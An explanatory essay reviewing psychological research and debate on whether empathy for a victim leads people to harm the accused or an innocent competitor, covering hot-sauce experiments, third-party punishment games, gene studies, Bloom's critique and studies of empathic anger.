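# Empathy for a victim as a cause of aggression toward others

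## What is being claimed, and how it is measured

People who feel for a victim sometimes become more willing to hurt somebody else, usually the person the victim blames. For example, a friend tells you over dinner that a colleague humiliated her by reading parts of her report aloud to the team and mocking what she had written. You have never met him and have heard only her version, but by the end of the meal you want him to suffer for it. Psychologists disagree about how often feeling for a victim has this effect and which of the observer's feelings is responsible.

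In this case you are the *observer*, who was not hurt but learns of the suffering and may act on it. Your friend is the *victim*. The colleague is the *accused*, since he may or may not have done what she describes. There may also be a *competitor*, whose interests conflict with your friend's but who has done her no wrong, such as a teammate applying for the promotion she wants. Some experiments concern harm to competitors rather than to the accused.

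### What the observer feels

The word "empathy" covers several states that often occur together but can also occur separately. *Perspective taking* means working out what another person thinks and feels. You do it when you realise that your friend took her teammates' silence for agreement. It doesn't require warmth, so the colleague may also have been good at it, if he knew which sentences to read out.

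*Emotional sharing* means feeling what the other person feels, so that your own face goes hot as she describes the meeting. It differs from understanding what someone feels. *Role of external factors in affect sharing and their neural bases*, a review of brain research, gives the example of seeing someone cry and understanding that they are sad without becoming sad yourself. Shared distress is unpleasant, and McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) point out in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* that a distressed observer can either relieve the sufferer or get away from her. Someone hearing about the meeting could get away by changing the subject.

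*Empathic concern*, also called sympathy or compassion, is feeling for someone in need and wishing that person were better off. If a colleague has mistreated your friend, an apology or a transfer to a kinder team might satisfy that wish. Changing the subject would not, because your friend would be no better off. The definition does not require that the colleague suffer, and much of the dispute concerns the difference between wishing one person well and wishing another harm.

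*Anger at unfairness* (Batson, Kennedy and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three forms of anger. *Personal anger* is anger at being harmed yourself, so if someone harms your friend, only your friend can feel it. *Empathic anger* is anger at seeing someone you care about harmed. *Moral outrage* is anger at the violation of a moral standard, whoever was hurt.

Going by how it feels, your anger at the colleague could be either empathic anger or moral outrage. One way to tell is to imagine that he had mocked a report by somebody you cannot stand. If you would no longer be angry, it was empathic anger; if you would still be angry, at least part of it was moral outrage. You can also imagine that your friend had signed up for an exercise in which colleagues harshly criticize one another's drafts, and that hers came off badly. You might be cross with him even though he had broken no rule and there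 was nothing to be morally outraged about.

Asking people how angry they are does not reveal the kind of anger, so experimenters vary its causes. O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues (2010), in *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?*, doubt that any measurement can separate personal anger from moral outrage. In their experiment, either the participant or a stranger was excluded from a pleasant experience, fairly or unfairly. Moral outrage should arise when the exclusion is unfair, whoever is excluded.

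### What counts as aggression

Most researchers reserve the word "aggression" for behaviour intended to harm another person who does not want the harm, according to Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, an introductory psychology text. A dentist's painful injection does not count, because the dentist intends the injection but not the harm. Wanting the colleague to be punished does not count either, because it is a wish rather than behaviour. Anger is also distinct from aggression. ISRA's *Anger, Aggression, and Violence* describes it as an emotion that can push people towards destruction or into peaceful protest.

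The definition covers harm whether or not the target deserves it. If you write to the colleague's manager hoping the colleague will lose his bonus, that is technically aggression, even if he is guilty and the penalty is mild. Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025), in *When empathy leads to aggression*, accept that one can describe punishment as aggression with prosocial motives. So a headline that empathy "leads to aggression" may refer only to a wish to see a bully disciplined.

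It matters which kind of harm a study measured. Deserved punishment is a response to what the accused did, so a fair-minded observer would drop it on learning that the accusation was false. Spiteful harm exceeds anything the deed could justify, or has no deed behind it. Harm to an innocent competitor involves no accusation, so hearing the accused's side of the story would not protect, for example, a woman who wants the same promotion as the victim. Harm to a competitor is also the most useful kind for testing a theory. An observer who hurts the accused may be acting from concern, anger or a belief about justice, but one who hurts a competitor has nobody to blame, which makes anger and justice much weaker explanations.

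### Inducing empathy, and measuring it as a trait

To test whether empathy causes a behavior, researchers have to change how much empathy people feel. The usual method dates from the late 1960s and became popular in the 1980s. Participants hear or read about a person in distress, for instance in a recorded radio interview. Beforehand, researchers tell half of them to imagine how the person feels about what has happened and how it has affected her life, and tell the other half to stay objective and detached. Afterwards everyone rates how compassionate, tender or sympathetic they feel. If the "imagine" group reports more concern, the researchers conclude that the instructions worked and compare what the groups do next.

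Participants told to imagine a person's feelings report more concern than those told to stay objective, but mainly because trying to stay objective lowers concern. McAuliffe and colleagues gathered 177 comparisons from 85 papers and expressed each as a difference in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing results measured on different scales. Participants with the "imagine" instruction reported 0.68 standard deviations more concern than those with the "objective" instruction. Some of the experiments also had a group with no instruction. Compared with that group, staying objective lowered concern by 0.45 standard deviations, while imagining the person's feelings raised it by only 0.08, a difference that could easily be chance. In one of these experiments, people with no instruction averaged 5.67 on a seven-point scale of concern, and people trying to stay objective still averaged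 5.07.

Most listeners feel for a suffering person unprompted, so the standard experiment compares ordinary concern with damped concern. If the "imagine" group does more harm to a third person, that may be because detachment reduced harm in the other group. This would still be evidence about concern, but people who are trying to stay detached may also be less angry and may listen differently, so the difference could come from something other than concern. In the wording that McAuliffe and colleagues reproduce as typical, the "imagine" group is even told that it need not attend to all the information.

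Researchers can also induce empathy by changing how a person is described, without giving participants an instruction. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* reports that participants who had lost out in an unfair division of money judged full punishment less appropriate when the person who had divided it was described as being in need. Observers can feel concern for the accused as well as for the victim, depending partly on what they know about each.

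Other studies measure empathy without inducing it. Some assess it as a trait, with questionnaires about how people usually react to others' troubles, and others record how sorry each participant feels in the moment. This is easier and captures differences that people bring from ordinary life, but it cannot establish that empathy causes aggression. People who score high on concern also differ from low scorers in other ways (women, for example, report more concern than men on average), and any of these could account for a difference in how they treat the accused.

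### Rating scales, hot sauce and noise

The simplest way to measure harm is to ask people how harshly they would punish someone. Camara and colleagues showed 110 volunteers, mostly students, short animated scenes in which one person hurt another on purpose, hurt another by accident, or damaged an object. After each scene, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how sorry they felt for the victim, how mean the perpetrator was, and how harshly they would punish him. The average punishment was about 55 for deliberate harm to a person and 21 for accidental harm. In the deliberate scenes, participants who felt sorrier for the victim also chose harsher punishment. The correlation was strong, at about 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a second study of 310 people, it was 0.61.

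It is hard to infer cause and effect from these numbers because nobody manipulated the concern. A viewer who thinks the blow was vicious will probably push both sliders to the right. Moving a slider also has no consequences for the viewer and hurts no one, so the ratings measure an attitude to punishment, which some people would never act on.

Other tasks measure aggression by what participants do. In the best-known one, which Elson (2014) describes, a participant plays a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round punishes the loser with an electric shock or, in later versions, a blast of noise, and the intensity or duration the participant chooses is the measure of aggression. The game has a drawback for studying observers because the supposed opponent also punishes the participant, which brings in personal anger.

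Some researchers measure aggression by having participants decide how much hot sauce a stranger who dislikes spicy food will have to eat. The stranger need not have done anything to the participant or to anyone else. Buffone and Poulin used this measure with 162 people in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014). They induced empathy for one person and recorded how much sauce participants gave to that person's competitor.

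It is unclear how closely any of this resembles real violence. *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (McCarthy and Elson, 2018) explains that law and ethics restrict laboratories to very mild forms of aggression. *Measuring aggression in the lab is hard* (2016), an essay that mostly defends such tasks, calls them pragmatic but not ideal. Its other examples include sticking pins into a doll that represents another person and choosing how long someone must hold an uncomfortable yoga pose. Sceptics ask whether a loud noise is harmful at all. A participant who thinks of a spoonful of sauce as a prank may not intend harm, so the act may not fit the definition of aggression.

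### The third-party punishment game

Economists prefer to measure harm in money and to charge people for inflicting it. *Third-party punishment* is harm or cost that someone who was not wronged imposes on the accused. The standard test comes from Fehr and Fischbacher's 2004 experiment in Zurich, reported in *Third-party punishment and social norms*. The participants were students who never learned one another's identity.

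Three people play. Player A receives 30 Swiss francs (about 24 dollars at the time), player B receives nothing and player C receives 15 francs. A may give B any sum up to 15 francs, in steps of 3. Because the roles were assigned by chance, the obvious fair division is half each. B can do nothing about A's choice, but C can give up francs to make A lose three for each one. C gets nothing in return and will not meet the others again, so a player who cared only about money would give up nothing. In the terms used above, A is the accused, B the victim and C the observer.

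About 60% of the observers punished A when B got less than half, and this share was roughly the same however unequal the division was. The size of the penalty grew with the unfairness. When A kept everything, C gave up 4.20 francs on average, which cost A 12.60. That still left A with 17.40 francs, more than the 15 from an equal split. Players who shared equally lost almost nothing, which suggests that most deductions were a response to unfairness rather than spite.

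The result comes from only 22 observers, so 60% means about 13 people. The result also varies by population. Henrich and Henrich ran the game in two Fijian villages for *Fairness Without Punishment* and found the villagers substantially less willing to punish than American students.

In a further experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher compared observers with victims who could punish for themselves. For each 10 points (out of 100) by which A's gift fell short of half, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and observers about 2. People will pay to punish a wrong done to someone else, but less than to punish a wrong done to themselves. About a quarter of the observers in this version also took small amounts from some players who had given away *more* than half, so a victim's suffering could not have been the motive in those cases.

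The game records what C does but not what C feels, which is a large gap when the subject is empathy. C may pity B, be angry that A broke a rule of fairness, or merely dislike seeing A end up richer than C. In the Zurich version, C also set a penalty for every possible gift before learning A's real one, which may have weakened any emotion. C could only deduct money or do nothing, a choice that critics think encourages punishment. To test the role of empathy, researchers have to measure or induce it separately and see whether the deductions change.

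### Three views of the cause

On one view, represented by Buffone and Poulin, caring about a victim can be enough to make people harm someone else, even someone who has provoked nobody. In University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014), Poulin says that the effect is not about anger or a sense of personal threat. A rival view, which builds on distinctions drawn by Batson and colleagues, holds that anger and blame cause the aggression and that concern merely tends to accompany them. A third view holds that concern leads mostly to help and rarely to revenge on behalf of strangers. Consistent with this view, *Helping or punishing strangers* reports that observers high in empathic concern preferred to help the victim of an unfair division, while those low in it preferred to punish.

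These views differ on two questions. The first is whether concern for the victim itself causes the harm. If you came to care more about your friend while your opinion of her colleague stayed the same, would you treat him any worse? The second is which victims observers will do harm for, since people who would harm someone for a friend may not do so for a stranger with the same story.

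## The view that caring about a victim is enough to make people harm someone else

Daniel Batson, a social psychologist, has spent decades testing whether people ever help others for the others' own sake, rather than for praise or relief from an unpleasant feeling. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he argues that they do, because empathic concern produces altruistic motivation, a state whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare. He reports quite strong support for this from 35 years of laboratory experiments.

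That goal concerns only one person. Suppose the manager asks you about your friend and the teammate competing with her for promotion. You might forget to mention the teammate's best work, without feeling any anger. You may also care about fairness, but Batson treats that as a separate motive, and your concern for your friend may be stronger.

This account predicts harm only when it helps the victim. Once your friend has the promotion, concern for her gives you no reason to keep undermining her teammate. Anger could easily last longer, because an angry person may want someone to suffer even when nobody benefits.

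### Moving one child up the list

In 1995 Batson and his co-workers published two experiments on whether concern for one person can lead people to act unfairly. In one, each participant played a supervisor who assigned other people to tasks that affected their welfare. Some supervisors first read a message from one of the workers, and some of these were also given instructions meant to make them feel for that worker. Supervisors without the empathy instructions tended to assign the tasks fairly, while those with them were significantly more likely to favour the worker they felt for. Yet the supervisors who showed favouritism agreed with the others that it was less fair and less moral, so their concern hadn't changed their idea of fairness.

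In the other, better-known experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness. The psychologist Paul Bloom explains in a talk, recorded in Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), that nothing could save her but a treatment could ease her suffering. She was on a waiting list behind other terminally ill children whose need was more urgent. The researchers gave participants the usual instructions to stay objective or to imagine her feelings, then asked whether to move her up the list. About three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings wanted to move her up, compared with one-third of those who stayed objective, according to the passage from Bloom's book in Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016).

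A gap of about 40 percentage points is large for an instruction that takes a minute to read. The objective instruction causes most of the difference in such experiments, so the objective listeners may have been unusually fair, and the others may have reacted much as anyone would to a dying child. If anything, that would make the result more worrying, since it suggests that ordinary concern is enough to make most people move someone up the queue.

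Moving Sheri ahead of other children harmed them, since they would have waited longer for relief. It wasn't aggression, because the participants didn't want the other children to suffer, and the other children's suffering didn't help Sheri. If the charity had found money to treat everybody at once, her supporters would presumably have been pleased.

Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, extend the point to social dilemmas, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each member can do better by putting resources elsewhere. They conclude that altruism towards one person can threaten the common good more than selfishness does. Here too, the damage is a side effect of helping. To test whether concern can produce aggression, researchers need a case in which hurting one person is the means of helping another.

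### Conflicts that people remembered

Buffone and Poulin's 2014 paper contains a survey and an experiment. For the survey, 69 psychology students recalled a serious conflict in the past year between someone they cared about and another person. The conflict could be anything from a dispute at work to a physical assault. The students rated how emotionally harmful it had been for the person they cared about and how much empathic concern they had felt at the time. They also reported whether they had confronted the other party physically, verbally or in some other way. Each kind of confrontation added one point to an aggression score that ran from 0 to 3.

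The journal's parent society wrote in PsyPost's *Exploring the connection between empathy, neurohormones and aggression* (2014) that people who felt empathy were more aggressive, provided that the person they cared about was distressed. The figures are less clear. Farsides (2015) reports them from the paper and its online appendix in a highly critical blog post, *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?* When the conflict had done little emotional harm, students who felt more concern reported fewer kinds of confrontation. The standardised coefficient was −0.54, which means that a student one standard deviation higher in concern scored about half a standard deviation lower in aggression. When the conflict had done serious harm, the coefficient was +0.28, with a p-value of 0.09. If concern and confrontation were unrelated, a link at least that strong would still appear about nine times in a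 hundred, and psychologists usually require fewer than five.

So the survey supports the claim that concern is associated with different behaviour in mild and serious conflicts. It only weakly supports the claim that made the headlines, which is that concern makes people more aggressive when someone they love has been badly hurt.

The aggression score is also odd because, as Farsides points out, it counts kinds of confrontation and ignores how severe they were. The "other" kind included going to the police or fetching help, so a woman who phoned the police while someone mugged her husband would score the same as a man who beat someone up every day for a month. Of the 69 students, 43 scored zero, 21 scored one, 5 scored two and nobody scored three, so the analysis depends on a small number of memories.

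Buffone and Poulin took account of trait aggression, meaning how aggressive a person usually is, and of how threatened the students themselves had felt. This addresses the possibility that hot-tempered people both feel more strongly and fight more. It doesn't rule out anger at the person who hurt their friend, which even a mild-mannered student may well have felt. Poulin told the University at Buffalo that the survey result "wasn't surprising". He and Buffone considered aggression without any provocation to be new, and they needed the experiment to test for it.

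### Hot sauce for an innocent competitor

The 162 participants, again psychology students, read a letter supposedly from another student on their course. The letter said the writer had just bought a car and had never been so short of money. In one version the writer wasn't bothered, expected things to improve soon and mentioned at least having a new car. In the other the writer was scared and wondered what would happen if an unexpected bill came. Half the readers of each version got the objective instruction and half got the "imagine" instruction.

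The participants then learned that the writer would compete against another student in a maths contest for a 20-dollar prize. They knew nothing bad about this student. The researchers said they were studying how pain affects mental performance and were using hot sauce to cause the pain. Each participant chose how much hot sauce the competitor would have to swallow, from none to three teaspoons in half-teaspoon steps. Buffone told PsyPost that participants knew the sauce would be painful and hinder performance, so a larger dose gave the letter writer a better chance of winning.

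Farsides gives each group's average on a scale from 1 (no sauce) to 7 (three teaspoons). The brackets show these averages converted to teaspoons.

| Letter writer | Reader imagined the writer's feelings | Reader stayed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Scared about money | 4.70 (1.85 tsp) | 3.57 (1.29 tsp) |
| Not bothered | 3.91 (1.46 tsp) | 4.64 (1.82 tsp) |

Readers who imagined the writer's feelings gave the competitor over half a teaspoon more than objective readers did when the writer was scared, but about a third of a teaspoon less when the writer wasn't bothered. Buffone and Poulin reported this as an interaction, in which the empathy instruction increased the dose only if the person in need was distressed.

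This experiment is the best evidence for the view that concern is enough. The researchers assigned the letters and instructions at random, so differences in temperament or impulsiveness are unlikely to explain the result, and according to PsyPost's summary, the study ruled out both. There was nobody to blame, but the competitor's discomfort improved the writer's chances. In the waiting-list experiment, by contrast, making another child suffer could not have helped Sheri.

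The bottom right cell of the table is hard to reconcile with this view. Readers who stayed objective about a cheerful student had the least reason to feel concern, yet they gave the competitor 1.82 teaspoons. Readers who imagined the feelings of a frightened student had the most reason, and they gave 1.85. If concern makes people inflict pain, those amounts should be far apart. Averaged over both letters, and assuming the groups were of equal size, readers who imagined the student's feelings gave only a tenth of a teaspoon more than those who stayed objective.

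Farsides suggests using the two groups that read the cheerful letter as a rough baseline, since neither had an obvious reason to be aggressive. Readers who imagined the frightened student's feelings gave barely more than the higher of these two groups, and readers who tried to be objective about her gave less than the lower. On that reading, the instruction to be objective may have lowered the dose more than empathy raised it. Buffone and Poulin could reply that imagining the feelings of someone who feels fine should reduce concern for her, which would explain why that group gave less. It wouldn't explain why people who tried to be objective about the cheerful student gave so much.

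Farsides also found no report of whether the imagining readers felt more concern than the others, or whether readers noticed the difference in distress. This would have been worth checking, because inducing empathy doesn't always have the expected effect. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game* describes an experiment in which one person divided a sum of money and the other had to accept the division. The researchers expected a widely used perspective-taking exercise to make the divider more generous, but they found no effect.

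Giving the sauce may not have been aggression at all. The researchers had announced, in capital letters, that they needed somebody to be in pain, so a participant who chose a teaspoon may just have been cooperating. Farsides adds that wanting a hard-up student to win 20 dollars is a bias in her favour and need not involve hostility to her competitor. This second objection is weaker than he thinks. Someone who deliberately causes pain to spoil another person's chances intends the pain, whatever the further aim, and the view being tested is that people will do this out of kindness. The first objection is harder to answer. The participants used a mild, safe and officially approved method, and it was the only thing they could do for the student they had read about. We can't tell from the result whether they would have hurt the competitor if they could have helped the student in some other way.

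The experiment would have been much more informative if some participants had assigned sauce to a student who wasn't competing with the letter writer. Hurting that student would have helped nobody, so concern for the letter writer should have made no difference to the dose. If readers in the imagining group had still given more, the cause would have to be something other than a wish to help, perhaps general agitation.

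Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in the twelve years since, although the university's page for *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* lists 57 citations. The closest study may be a dissertation by Taya Cohen, who used the same hot-sauce method to study relations between groups. She found that the effects of empathic perspective taking depended on people's gender, their usual level of concern and how prone they were to guilt. The original hot-sauce result comes from one experiment with about 40 people in each group, so it is only a reasonable first finding.

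### Hormones and genes

Buffone and Poulin also claimed to have found part of the biological cause. They used participants' saliva to identify which variants of two genes each person carried. OXTR is the gene for the oxytocin receptor, the molecule through which the hormone oxytocin acts on a cell, and AVPR1a is the gene for a vasopressin receptor. Oxytocin plays a part in attachment between mothers and children. In animals, vasopressin is linked to aggression in defence of a mate or offspring.

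On this view, concern for anyone in need draws on the same system as a parent's care for a child. A parent bird will attack a cat that comes near its nest, and according to the theory, concern for a victim brings some of the same readiness to attack. If concern affects people differently depending on how their receptors respond to the hormones involved in caregiving, that would suggest that caregiving causes the harm and that anger isn't necessary.

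According to PsyPost, people with two short copies of the vasopressin receptor gene were less aggressive in both studies than people with a long version. In one of the studies, people with two G's at site rs53576 on the oxytocin receptor gene were more aggressive than people with at least one A. In the survey, both genes mattered in combination with concern and the threat to a loved one. In the experiment, according to the abstract, the oxytocin gene mattered in combination with the empathy instruction, while the vasopressin gene mattered only when the letter writer was also distressed. Farsides notes that another vasopressin variant the researchers tested had no such effect.

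The samples were far too small to show whether a gene changes the effect of concern in mild and serious conflicts. Testing this in the survey meant dividing its participants into eight groups. For one of the genes, only 51 students had usable results, which leaves about six per group. Only 16 students carried an A at the oxytocin site, or about four per group, so one student's memory of shouting at someone could shift a group's average. The experiment was larger but would still have had only about 20 people per group.

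Studies of this type are called candidate-gene studies. Researchers choose a gene for its known biology, then look for a link between its variants and some behaviour. These studies were popular for about twenty years and have a poor record. Common variants usually have tiny effects on behaviour, so a small study can only detect an implausibly large effect, and most such findings are flukes. When geneticists tested the most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of up to hundreds of thousands of people, those genes predicted depression no better than genes with no special connection to it. That doesn't prove Buffone and Poulin wrong about different genes and a different behaviour, but a result from groups of four and six deserves almost no confidence until someone replicates it in a much larger sample.

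Other studies of these two genes are also inconsistent. *Oxytocin receptor and vasopressin receptor 1a genes are respectively associated with emotional and cognitive empathy* (2015) found that the vasopressin gene was linked only to understanding what others feel, not to sharing it. This doesn't fit well with a theory in which the vasopressin gene works through tenderness. Moons, Way and Taylor studied 68 men and 98 women in *Oxytocin and vasopressin receptor polymorphisms interact with circulating neuropeptides to predict human emotional reactions to stress* (2014). Men with high vasopressin after a stressful task and one version of its receptor gene reported more anger, but women showed no such pattern. This study was also small and looked at a different variant, but it suggests that anger could just as well explain a link between vasopressin and aggression, which is the explanation that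 Buffone and Poulin wanted to exclude.

The hormones themselves may still matter. *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012) randomly assigned men to receive oxytocin or a placebo, which is a much better test than comparing people who happen to have different genes. Oxytocin motivated the men not to cooperate with a rival group, in order to protect vulnerable members of their own. But oxytocin may work by reducing fear. *Aggression in Women*, a review, describes an experiment in which breastfeeding women, who typically have high oxytocin, were more aggressive in a laboratory task than women who weren't breastfeeding. They also had a lower stress response to provocation, and the reviewers think that oxytocin may remove a sense of danger that normally holds women back from retaliating. If so, oxytocin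 makes people bolder but doesn't give them their reason for attacking.

### Bloom's case against empathy

Bloom has done more than anyone to bring this idea to the public, in a 2014 essay and a 2016 book, both called *Against Empathy*. He compares empathy to a spotlight that, in the version TED published, "shines brightly on those we love" and dims for strangers. In the essay, he says that empathy attaches us to particular individuals and is insensitive to numbers, so one sick child with a name can move us more than a hundred unnamed ones. It is also stronger for people who look like us or share our nationality.

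The argument about violence rests on the idea that empathy works like a spotlight, focusing on some people and leaving out others. When someone describes an atrocity, the victim has a face and a story, while the people who would die in a retaliatory war are numerous and mostly unknown. An observer guided by empathy therefore counts the victim's suffering and overlooks theirs. In Guernica's *The Trouble with Empathy*, Bloom says that stories of one person's suffering could lead a country into a war that kills millions.

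In *The Dark Side of Empathy*, published in The Atlantic, Bloom writes that he would feel a certain satisfaction if the leaders of ISIS were wiped out. He doesn't think that they threaten him or his family, and he doesn't regard them as vermin, so the usual explanations of hatred don't fit. He then turns to Buffone and Poulin's research for evidence. But their experiment was designed to exclude blame, and the student who had to swallow the hot sauce had only entered a maths contest. It can't tell us much about Bloom's reaction to the leaders of ISIS, who had committed terrible crimes, because his satisfaction could be either empathic anger or moral outrage.

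Bloom also cites a meta-analysis led by David Vachon, which found that differences in empathy account for only about 1% of the differences in aggression, a correlation of about 0.1 in size. According to The Psychologist, it covered verbal, physical and sexual aggression. Bloom uses the figure to argue that a lack of empathy doesn't make people cruel. It supports that argument well, but it doesn't support the idea that empathic people are more violent. Empathy might restrain people from hurting those they feel for and encourage them to hurt those people's enemies, and these opposite effects could produce an average near zero. It could also make little difference either way. Callous people punish harshly too, so a society with less empathy wouldn't necessarily be more lenient.

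The most damaging reply to Bloom concerns his terms. By "empathy" he means emotional sharing, which he contrasts with compassion, a more distanced warmth and concern that he recommends. *Feeling No Pain*, a review of his book in The American Scholar, objects that the terms are slippery and that most people who praise empathy mean what Bloom calls compassion. The distinction matters for aggression because Buffone and Poulin's survey asked people how compassionate, sympathetic and tender they felt, and Poulin describes the results as being about "empathic concern or compassion". If they are right, the dangerous feeling is the one Bloom recommends. He can't cite their experiment against emotional sharing and then offer compassion as the safe alternative.

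Bloom has separate evidence for preferring compassion. The neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues trained one group to share other people's suffering and another to respond to it with warmth and care. Those who learned to share suffering felt worse, even about everyday situations, while those who learned compassion felt better and became more altruistic. These are good reasons for a nurse to choose compassion. But Singer measured the helper's mood and willingness to help, and none of the results Bloom describes shows how a compassionate person treats a third party who stands in the victim's way. Bloom also says that feeling needs the guidance of self-control and a sense of justice, and following that advice would protect the competitor whether empathy or compassion turned out to be the dangerous feeling.

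Mina Cikara, a psychologist at Harvard who studies conflict between groups, told The Psychologist that people are "punishing emotionally rather than to restore the victim". That supports Bloom's view that feeling drives retaliation. It is hard to reconcile with Batson's view that the goal of concern is to make the victim better off. If people keep punishing when it doesn't help the victim, concern alone can't be their reason.

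Other critics accept that empathy is biased but argue that this can change. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that we empathise more readily with people who are near to us and can't empathise with large numbers of people. But empathising involves imagining what others feel, which we can do deliberately as well as automatically. We can therefore use reason to direct empathy towards people we would otherwise ignore, and they argue that the resulting concern supports a sense of justice. Some evidence suggests that empathy can reach further than Bloom allows, since people who donate organs to strangers show unusually strong empathic responses to the suffering of distant others.

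If Persson and Savulescu are right, you could correct for empathy's narrow focus by briefly imagining how someone else would feel, such as your friend's teammate, who would lose the promotion because of what you left out. Buffone and Poulin did not ask their participants to imagine the feelings of the student who was about to take a maths test with a burning mouth.

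## The view that anger and blame do the harm, not concern

If your friend tells you how her colleague humiliated her, you will probably feel sorry for her and angry with him at about the same time. If anger and blame cause aggression toward him, your sorrow contributes only if it makes you angrier or lowers your opinion of him.

Concern might lead to aggression by causing anger. You care about your friend, so you get angry on her behalf and write to her colleague's manager. Alternatively, her story might separately make you feel sorrow because she was hurt and anger because her colleague behaved badly. People who felt sorrier would then tend to punish more, even though their sorrow didn't cause them to.

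Both versions imply that you would not harm your friend's innocent rival for promotion, however much you care about your friend. Buffone and Poulin's hot-sauce result is therefore very important to this dispute, despite its weaknesses.

### Anger on a victim's behalf

Most research on empathy has treated it as a sad or tender feeling. In his doctoral dissertation, *Empathic anger is a predictor of punishing and helping behaviors*, Vitaglione (1998) asked whether empathy can also take the form of anger. Over three studies, he developed a questionnaire measuring how readily people get angry on behalf of others. In a fourth, he measured how angry participants were about one victim's treatment. The angrier they were, the more likely they were to help the victim and to punish the person responsible. People who scored high on the questionnaire did more of both because they became angrier about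 the victim's treatment.

In a fifth study, Vitaglione asked participants how much time they would volunteer for helping and for punishing. He reports that anger increased the time for helping, but he reports no such effect for punishing. In *Assessing a New Dimension of Empathy* (2003), which he later published with his adviser, Mark Barnett, empathic anger again predicted a desire to help the victim and to punish the offender.

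These results fit the idea of a chain, but the researchers measured only desires and offers of time, and they measured people's anger rather than causing it. The results also complicate the view that anger is destructive and concern is kind, since the angriest participants were also the most willing to help.

Cairo (2020), in *Empathic Anger and Personal Anger in Response to Fairness Violations*, ran three experiments to test what such anger motivates people to do. In two of them, people who saw someone treat a stranger unfairly typically chose to punish the offender rather than help the stranger. They were as likely to punish as people who were treated unfairly themselves. Cairo suggests that low concern for the stranger explains why few of them helped. In the third experiment, when participants had to give something up to act, most compensated themselves or avoided the decision.

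If Cairo is right about the low concern, her participants punished without caring much about the victim, which is good evidence that punishment doesn't require concern. "Empathic" is then an odd name for their anger, which may have been about the unfairness rather than the person who suffered it.

Gummerum, Van Dillen and colleagues (2016) provide better evidence that anger causes punishment. They made some participants angry about something unrelated to the upcoming decision, and those participants then punished very unequal divisions of money more than participants in a neutral mood did. Because the anger had nothing to do with the victim, it could hardly have come from concern for them.

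Anger isn't the only emotion that leads people to punish. Nelissen and Zeelenberg, in *Moral emotions as determinants of third-party punishment* (2009), manipulated anger and guilt separately and found that either was enough to make observers punish, and neither was necessary. For example, someone who would feel guilty about letting a bully get away with it may report him calmly. The view is therefore more plausible if it includes blame as well as anger, since people can blame someone without feeling angry.

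### Does anger at unfairness need empathy?

The dispute over moral outrage matters here because it affects how much of the harm can be traced to concern for the victim. Concern is partly responsible for what people do in anger if they have to care about a victim before her mistreatment can anger them. But if unfairness is enough to make people angry, observers can become aggressive toward the accused without caring about the victim at all.

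Batson and colleagues suspected that much of what people call moral outrage is empathic anger. Using games in which people can treat one another unfairly, they found that observers' anger depended partly on their empathic concern for the victim. That is hard to explain if the anger was purely about a broken rule, since the rule is the same whoever suffers.

O'Mara and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment on exclusion from a pleasant experience. The pattern of anger and retaliation fitted personal anger and revenge rather than moral outrage, and they concluded that others had exaggerated how common and powerful moral outrage is. They may be right about small injustices, but missing out on a pleasant experience is a mild misfortune, and people who are indifferent to it might still be outraged by cruelty to a stranger.

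The experiments by Batson and colleagues are also hard to interpret because they didn't vary the wrongness of the act and the harm to the victim independently (Landmann and Hess, 2016, *What elicits third-party anger?*). An unfair division of money is wrong and also leaves somebody poorer, so an angry observer could be reacting to either.

Landmann and Hess varied wrongdoing and loss separately in a newspaper article about an elderly couple who invested money on a bank assistant's advice. In some versions the assistant knew that the fund was risky and earned a bonus for selling it, while in others even experts hadn't known about the risk. The couple either lost a lot of money or waited until the fund recovered and got everything back. The four combinations included a dishonest assistant who did no lasting damage and an honest one whose clients lost heavily.

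The researchers analysed answers from 136 visitors to a university open day in Berlin, who rated their feelings from 1 to 5. Compassion for the couple averaged 2.88 when they lost money and 2.34 when they didn't, and the assistant's honesty made no detectable difference to it. Anger at the assistant depended on his honesty, averaging 3.24 when he had known the risk and 2.39 when he hadn't. The couple's loss made no detectable difference to this anger.

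Participants also divided an imaginary sum between themselves and the assistant. They could keep 120 euros and give him the same, or accept less so that he got less. The harshest option left them with 60 euros and him with nothing. They punished the dishonest assistant more than the honest one. The couple's loss, the most obvious reason to feel for them, again had no clear effect on punishment.

A second study, with 85 psychology students, repeated the bank story and added one about researchers who had wrongly reported that a drug worked. The researchers had either faked their results or made an honest mistake, and the drug was for either high blood pressure or wrinkles. Readers were much angrier about faked results than about an honest mistake (3.39 against 2.12). This time the harm also affected anger, which averaged 3.09 for the blood-pressure drug and 2.49 for the wrinkle drug. Readers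 felt closer to patients with high blood pressure than to people with wrinkles, and once Landmann and Hess took this closeness into account, the effect of harm was no longer statistically significant. Readers seem to have felt some empathic anger, but more moral outrage.

The finding that fits this view most neatly also comes from the drug story. Readers punished the researchers more when the researchers had faked their results, and the readers' anger accounted for the increase. They also gave more to the patients when the illness was serious, which their compassion accounted for.

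The rest of the evidence is less clear. In the first study, people punished the dishonest assistant more, but differences in their reported anger did not explain it. In the second, the bank story had no clear effect on punishment. The groups were also small, so there could be real differences that weren't detected. In the students' version of the bank story, average anger was 3.04 when the couple lost money and 2.57 when they didn't, which is nearly as large as the difference in the drug story. I would guess that a victim's loss usually adds a little to people's anger, but much less than the offender's dishonesty does.

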